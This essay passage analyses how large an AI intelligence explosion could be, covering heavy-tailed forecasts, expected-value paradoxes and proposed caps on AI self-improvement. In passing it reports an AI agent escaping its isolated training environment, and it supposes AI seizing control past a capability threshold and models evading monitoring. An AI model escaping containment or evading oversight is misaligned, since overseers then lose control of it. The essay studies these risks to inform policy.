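| Shape above the median | Chance of exceeding 30 years | Chance of exceeding 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Any shape with a ceiling at 16 years | 0 | 0 |
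| Exponential | 0.1% | One in 10 billion |
| Lognormal | 0.7% | One in 10,000 |
| Power law | 2.3% | 0.5% |

Whoever fits a curve to the expert's two answers therefore chooses the tail, perhaps without the expert noticing. Asking for a 99th percentile would help distinguish the last three shapes, whose 99th percentiles are about 20, 27 and 56 years. But few people have practice judging one-in-a-hundred events, and their accuracy is hard to check. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 99th percentiles for a hundred independent questions, there is a 37% chance that no outcome exceeds its percentile and an 8% chance that three or more do.

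It is probably better to ask about the tail in steps. If an explosion has passed ten years of progress, how likely is it to pass 20? If it has passed 20, how likely is it to pass 40? Under the power law in the table, both answers are 40%. Under the lognormal they are about 22% and 13%, and under the exponential 10% and 1%. An expert on chips or training may then be able to say from experience what would stop the explosion between 20 and 40 years of progress.

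The tail estimate also depends on how the experts' answers are combined. If four experts put the chance of exceeding 30 years at 0.01% and a fifth puts it at 5%, the ordinary average is 1% and the geometric mean is 0.035%. The ordinary average suits a case where one of the five might have the right model and nobody knows which. The geometric mean stays close to the answer of the four confident experts, so the fifth has little effect on it.

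### Combining the evidence

A sensible procedure starts by fixing the unit and the period. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that AI developers compare models by perplexity, a way of expressing pretraining loss. That would provide a common scale, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, so the step from GPT-4o to o3 would be almost zero on that scale.

Forecasts in years of earlier progress are easier to interpret, if the forecaster also states the earlier pace. Three years of progress is 18 ECI points at the pace before reasoning models and 42 points at the pace since. A usable question might be how many years of progress, at 14 ECI points a year, a company will make in the first year after AI takes over all of its research.

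The next step is to weight several models that disagree about the tail. As an illustration, take Forethought's simulation, the heavy-tailed rival, and a third model in which a shortage of computing power keeps explosions small. Suppose the third model gives a 5% chance of three years of progress in one year and no chance of ten. (All three would first have to use the same definition of a year of progress.)

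| Weights (small explosions, Forethought, heavy tail) | At least 3 years | At least 10 years | At least 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 38%, 2% | 26% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 40%, 50%, 10% | 36% | 11% | 0.6% |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 47% | 14% | 1.1% |

Across these weights, the chance of three years varies by less than a factor of two, and the chance of 30 years by a factor of ten. A forecaster should publish the whole table, including the weights, because a single mean would hide this difference. The mean is infinite in every row, since even a 2% weight on the heavy-tailed model makes it infinite.

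Past technologies are more useful for choosing the weights than for estimating an exponent. Nuclear weapons brought a jump of more than a thousandfold. If that was the only such jump in Grace's 37 trends, the rate is about 3% per trend, with a 95% interval from under 0.1% to 14%. This rate is a crude guide to the chance of a radically new paradigm, because the trends were not a random sample and cover very different lengths of time. Still, it makes a weight of a few per cent easier to defend than zero or 50%.

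The last step is to write down in advance which observations, such as the gain per release, would change the weights. Epoch AI extends its trend to give a 90% interval of 165 to 175 ECI points for a record-setting AI model released on 3 December 2026. A score above 175 should therefore have about a 5% chance if the trend continues. If a growth model that allows large jumps gave such a score a 30% chance, seeing one would raise that growth model's weight from 10% to 40%. Much of that shift should be reversed if the company had saved up several improvements for one release.

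Generation times, meaning how long each new system takes to build, would also be informative. If a new system still takes three months to build, ten years of progress in one year requires four generations in a row that each gain two and a half years of progress. If the time has fallen to a week, each generation needs to gain only about ten weeks of progress. Ord suggests watching how quickly generation times fall, how far they could still fall, and how the returns to capability change as systems improve.

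The most valuable measurement would be how much AI speeds up research when computing power is held fixed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development, so the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. Outsiders also find it hard to separate the effects of better research from those of more computing power. In gw's interpretation, both contributed to the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, without any feedback from AI.

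A company could test for feedback by giving automated researchers a fixed stock of chips and timing successive doublings of software efficiency. With Forethought's median value for the effect of extra parallel labour, the doubling time would fall by 24% over eight doublings if r stayed at 1.2 and rise by 52% if r stayed at 0.8. The final doubling time would therefore be twice as long in the second case, which should be a large enough difference to detect. The test would show whether progress was accelerating over those eight doublings, but not whether the acceleration would continue.

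## What do rare large jumps do to expected value?

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A 10% chance of winning $1,000 has an expected value of $100. Economists and philosophers often use expected values to compare uncertain costs and benefits, but a few very large outcomes can account for most of the average even when they are unlikely.

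Suppose an intelligence explosion is equally likely to bring any gain between 6 and 16 OOMs. Forethought uses this range for the distance to the ceiling on software, and an explosion could stop well short of the ceiling, so the example is only an illustration. The median gain is 11 OOMs, a factor of 10¹¹. The mean factor is much larger:

(10¹⁶ − 10⁶) / (10 × ln 10) ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁴

The mean gain is over 4,000 times the median, and only about one explosion in seven would exceed it. The top tenth of cases, those above 15 orders of magnitude (OOMs), account for 90% of the mean. But if gains are measured in OOMs, the mean is 11, the same as the median, and the top tenth accounts for only 14% of it.

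Both calculations start from the same beliefs about the explosion. They differ in how much more a gain of 16 OOMs counts than a gain of 11, which is 100,000 times as much when counting factors and about one and a half times as much when counting OOMs. Other ways of valuing a gain give other answers:

| Value of a gain | Share of expected value from the top tenth of cases |
|---|---|
| Proportional to the factor | 90% |
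| Proportional to the square root of the factor | 68% |
| Proportional to the number of OOMs | 14% |
| Equal for all gains above 8 OOMs, zero below | 13% |
| Equal for all gains above 15 OOMs, zero below | 100% |

Whether the tail dominates therefore depends on the value attached to capability, and no measurement of AI progress can settle that.

### What a larger gain is worth

Some people have a reason to value gains in proportion to the factor of improvement. If AI systems could be conscious and live good lives, software that is a thousand times as efficient could support a thousand times as many of them on the same chips. Someone who thinks this would be a thousand times as good should care mostly about the largest explosions. Most other benefits, such as curing diseases, level off because each disease can be cured only once.

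Many harms depend on a threshold. If AI can take control from people once it reaches a certain level, going past that level adds little to the harm, and only the chance of reaching it matters. In the example, that chance is 80% if the threshold is at 8 OOMs and 40% if it is at 12. Research on where the threshold lies would then be much more useful than research on whether the largest explosions reach 16 OOMs or 20.

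AI might also pass a low threshold without an intelligence explosion. The economics writer Noah Smith doubts that the AI safety debate should centre on such explosions (Smith, 2026, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*).

### The dismal theorem

Economists have had a similar debate about climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that uncertainty about extreme outcomes can make the expected loss unbounded, a result he called the dismal theorem.

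The argument begins with how hard it is to learn a distribution's spread. If outcomes follow a bell curve and a forecaster knows its average and standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, an outcome six standard deviations below average has a chance of about one in a billion. If the forecaster has to estimate the standard deviation from nine observations, the chance rises to about one in 10,000, because the true spread may be much wider than the estimate. More observations lower this chance, but the tail still falls like a power law. Weitzman calls this "tail fattening".

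The argument also relies on money mattering more to people who have less of it. In a common economic model, each time a person's consumption halves, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable to them. If each further halving is more than a quarter as likely as the one before, the rarer cases add more to the average than the common ones, and the expected value of an extra dollar is infinite.

More generally, let z be the number of times consumption has shrunk by a factor of e (about 2.7), and let η be the strength of people's aversion to risk, which is 2 in this example. The expected value of an extra dollar is then the average of e^(ηz). A heavy-tailed distribution falls more slowly than any exponential, so if z has a heavy tail, this average is infinite for every positive η. Taken literally, the theorem implies that people should give up almost anything today to have slightly more in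 the worst futures. Weitzman concludes, more practically, that the danger from extreme outcomes can easily outweigh discounting, which gives less weight to costs further in the future.

A gain of x OOMs is a factor of 10^x, so the mean factor of an AI gain is the same kind of average, with 10^x in place of e^(ηz). If explosion size in OOMs has a heavy tail, the mean factor is therefore infinite.

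The Yale economist William Nordhaus replied that the dismal theorem holds only under special conditions. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus 2009), he agreed that the choice of distribution is important but found that many kinds of uncertainty don't meet those conditions. In a draft on the economics of tail events (Nordhaus 2010), he described the conditions as limits on both the structure of uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. The tail has to be heavy enough, and the value of an extra dollar has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would give up nearly everything it owned to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of total ruin, and no real society behaves like that.

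Setting a minimum level of consumption makes the expected value finite, but that value depends heavily on the minimum. Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption at least halves, and the chance of n or more halvings is 1% divided by n⁴. If consumption can halve at most 10 times, an extra dollar is worth 2.3 times as much on average as it is today. If it can halve up to 20 times, an extra dollar is worth about 75,000 times as much on average, and over 90% of that comes from the one-in-16-million chance of all 20 halvings.

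Nordhaus is probably right that the infinity comes from unrealistic assumptions, but even without it, the answer depends on a number nobody can measure. In a later exchange with Nordhaus, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

The same preferences make very large gains much less important than very large losses. When η is 2, wellbeing is proportional to −1/C, where C is consumption. Even infinite consumption would then raise a person's wellbeing only as much as halving their consumption would lower it. Someone with these preferences should care about the largest explosions mainly because of the harm they might do.

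### Moving the ceiling

A ceiling on software plays the same role as a minimum level of consumption. It makes the mean factor finite, but the mean then depends on where the ceiling is. In the table, the bottom of the range stays at 6 OOMs and the top varies.

| Largest possible gain | Mean factor | Mean in OOMs | Chance of more than 8 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 OOMs | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 9 | 67% |
| 16 OOMs | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 11 | 80% |
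| 20 OOMs | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 13 | 86% |
| 30 OOMs | 2 × 10²⁸ | 18 | 92% |

A small chance of a much higher ceiling can determine almost all of the mean factor. Forethought estimates that software, better chips and all of the Sun's energy would together give a gain of 32 OOMs. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to a gain that large and keeps the 6–16 range for the other 99%, the mean factor rises from 4 × 10¹⁴ to 10³⁰, while the mean in OOMs rises only from 11 to 11.2. The mean factor is therefore a poor summary of what the forecaster believes, because it depends almost entirely on the 1% chance, which is their least informed guess.

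### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Philosophers disagree about whether to follow expected value when it depends on very unlikely outcomes. Yudkowsky named the problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven is a good enough reason to believe in God. Nick Bostrom's 2009 dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* has an unarmed mugger ask Pascal for his wallet and promise to repay many times its value the next day. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. If Pascal puts the chance of repayment at one in a quadrillion, a promise of a quintillion extra days of happy life has an expected value of a thousand days, which is worth far more than his wallet.

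Pascal can refuse if bigger promises are less believable, but the probability of receiving x happy days must fall at least as fast as 1/x. Otherwise, some promise would be large enough to persuade him. For a power law, this requires a tail exponent of at least 1.

The same arithmetic appears in serious arguments about human extinction. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom takes 10¹⁶ as a low estimate of how many future human lives Earth could support. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average.

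Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) defends following expected value in such cases. *Fanaticism* here is the view that any chance of winning a prize, however tiny, is better than a certain modest benefit if the prize is large enough. Wilkinson accepts that this sounds wrong but argues that rejecting it is worse.

One way to reject fanaticism is to say that additional good things count for less when the world already contains many of them. Whether a gamble is worth taking then depends on how much good exists elsewhere, including how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which the gamble can't affect. Someone unsure about ancient Egypt might even refuse a gamble they know they would take whatever historians discovered. This is a strange way to make decisions, but some people will find it easier to accept than the fanatical choice of handing over the wallet.

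In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that every way of weighing small chances of huge payoffs has implausible consequences. In a version of their example, you have a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. Someone offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and your chance of getting them by 0.999. Every swap looks like a good deal, but after 10,000 swaps you have a one in 22,000 chance of 10^10,000 years and will otherwise die at once.

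Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it implies that you should give up something certain for a minuscule chance of something enormous. A theory that implies you should stop swapping tickets is timid, because following it means that at some point you turn down a vastly larger prize to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only other option is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before it, but the last is not better than the first. That means rejecting transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

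The simplest form of timidity is to ignore very small chances. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested treating any chance below one in 10,000 as zero, because that was roughly a healthy 56-year-old's chance of dying within a day, which people of that age don't worry about. His rule gives a finite value to the St Petersburg game, which pays $2 with a chance of 1/2, $4 with a chance of 1/4, $8 with a chance of 1/8, and so on. Without it, each prize adds $1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, though few people would pay even $100 to play. Under Buffon's rule, only the first 13 prizes count, and the game is worth $13. Bradley Monton defends a rule of this kind in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019).

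The rule's result depends on how one groups the outcomes. In the example with gains of 6–16 OOMs, the chance of a gain between 15 and 15.0005 OOMs is one in 20,000, and dividing the range this finely would put every outcome below Buffon's cut-off. A better rule is to remove the largest outcomes until their combined chance reaches the cut-off. Even then, small risks can add up. A company that makes a thousand decisions, each with an independent one in 20,000 chance of causing a disaster, has a nearly 5% chance of causing at least one.

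### Chances of 10–20%

Published estimates of the chance of a large jump are far above anything these philosophers would call tiny. Forethought's simulation, for example, gives an 18% chance of ten years of progress in one year. People insure their homes against fire, though the chance of one in a given year is well under 1%. If the true chance of such a jump were only 1.8%, a tenth of Forethought's figure, it would still justify precautions against a serious harm, even for someone who rejects fanaticism completely.

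People face tiny probabilities when they ask what difference they can make individually. A researcher might have a one in a million chance of preventing a disaster that would otherwise have a 10% chance of happening. Voters in a large country also have a tiny chance of changing the outcome, and most of them don't conclude that voting is pointless. If everyone ignored contributions this small, nobody would work on a risk that is large for society as a whole.

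Other arguments about AI do resemble the mugging. If a project is worthwhile only because it has a one-in-a-billion chance of a 10³⁰-fold gain, its proposer could justify almost anything by choosing a larger number. A useful check is to replace the factor with the number of OOMs, or with the chance of passing a threshold, and see whether the project still looks worthwhile.

### Rules that limit jumps

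Ord gives several reasons why governments or companies might want to restrict AI that improves AI. Such AI would probably speed up AI capabilities more than safety research or society's ability to respond. A single AI with bad aims could corrupt all its successors. The leading system's advantage of a few months could also grow so large that one developer would win everything. Ord lists possible restrictions without arguing for any of them, including limits on monthly capability gains, pauses when AI reaches certain levels, and bans on some methods of self-improvement.

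A limit on the level of capability cuts off the top of the distribution. If a rule stopped every explosion in the worked example at 10 OOMs, the mean factor would fall nearly 70,000-fold, to 6.4 × 10⁹. The mean in OOMs would fall only from 11 to 9.2, and the chance of passing 8 OOMs would stay at 80%. So if the dangerous threshold is 8 OOMs, the rule would remove almost all of the mean factor without preventing any of the harm.

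A speed limit allows the same final level but makes it take longer to reach. A limit of 47% a month is 2 OOMs a year, about twice the recent growth in effective compute. An explosion of 16 OOMs would then take at least eight years. No single year could bring more than 2 OOMs, so the distribution of one-year gains would have no heavy tail.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a different kind of delay, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026). After training a new model, a company would wait for some time before using internal models that can advance the frontier to develop stronger AI. This would set a minimum generation time, which Ord identifies as crucial. In the earlier example of a four-phase explosion, raising the minimum from one month to three made the gain after five years about 200 times smaller. If leading companies reported their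 generation times, as Ord suggests, regulators could check whether they were following such a rule. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Amodei's principles for legislation also include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

### OpenAI's proposal

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The companies would raise this limit as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but each company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they say the reason for both limiting AI and continuing to build it is to give people more power over their own future.

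They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that they don't say where to put the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They do say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

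Perplexity has advantages as a limit. A company can measure it on any text, and scores don't hit a maximum as they do on many benchmarks. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls the closely related pretraining loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks to using it this way.

A cap on how low a model's loss may fall could block a less capable model while allowing a more capable one, because loss doesn't capture progress from reinforcement learning. In an example from Kaplan reported by 凤凰网, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability scale, against 149 for o3.

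Companies could also easily make their loss look worse without making their models weaker. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, but it could be as capable as any other model.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models with unintended aims. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and Kaplan reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

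Ivanov used 19 downloadable models to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. If that carried over to the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress, so three years under it would still bring about a year and a half of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would carry over. The slowdown might also be smaller, because companies that could improve their models only through later training would presumably put more effort into it.

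Kaplan also recommends tracking how capable models are once they are fully trained, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. The last seems the most useful for limiting an explosion because it measures the feedback directly, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check.

### What limits would cost

A limit would cut off large benefits along with large risks. Anthropic's chief executive argues for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), even though he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

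Counting only people alive today, delaying advanced AI by a year would save more lives than it would lose if the delay reduced the chance of human extinction by more than roughly 0.4 percentage points. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of everyone alive. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths from the day it arrived, which is a generous assumption, each year of delay would mean that just under 0.4% of the population die who would otherwise have lived. Anyone who also counts future generations should accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

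Delay has a commercial cost too. In September an AI agent broke out of the isolated system where OpenAI was training it, and the company suspended work on its strongest models. According to Constantin, OpenAI says this pause had "a real competitive cost". Shared limits would spread that cost among companies, so a cautious one wouldn't fall behind.

A badly designed limit could make a later jump larger. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that companies would spend the time under a limit finding better ways to train models. If they made their software six times as efficient each year but couldn't use the improvements for two years, lifting the limit would release a 36-fold gain. Raising the limit in small steps would avoid most of that jump but lengthen the delay.

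The hardest problem is that a limit binds only those who accept it. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate one. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race ahead, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China.
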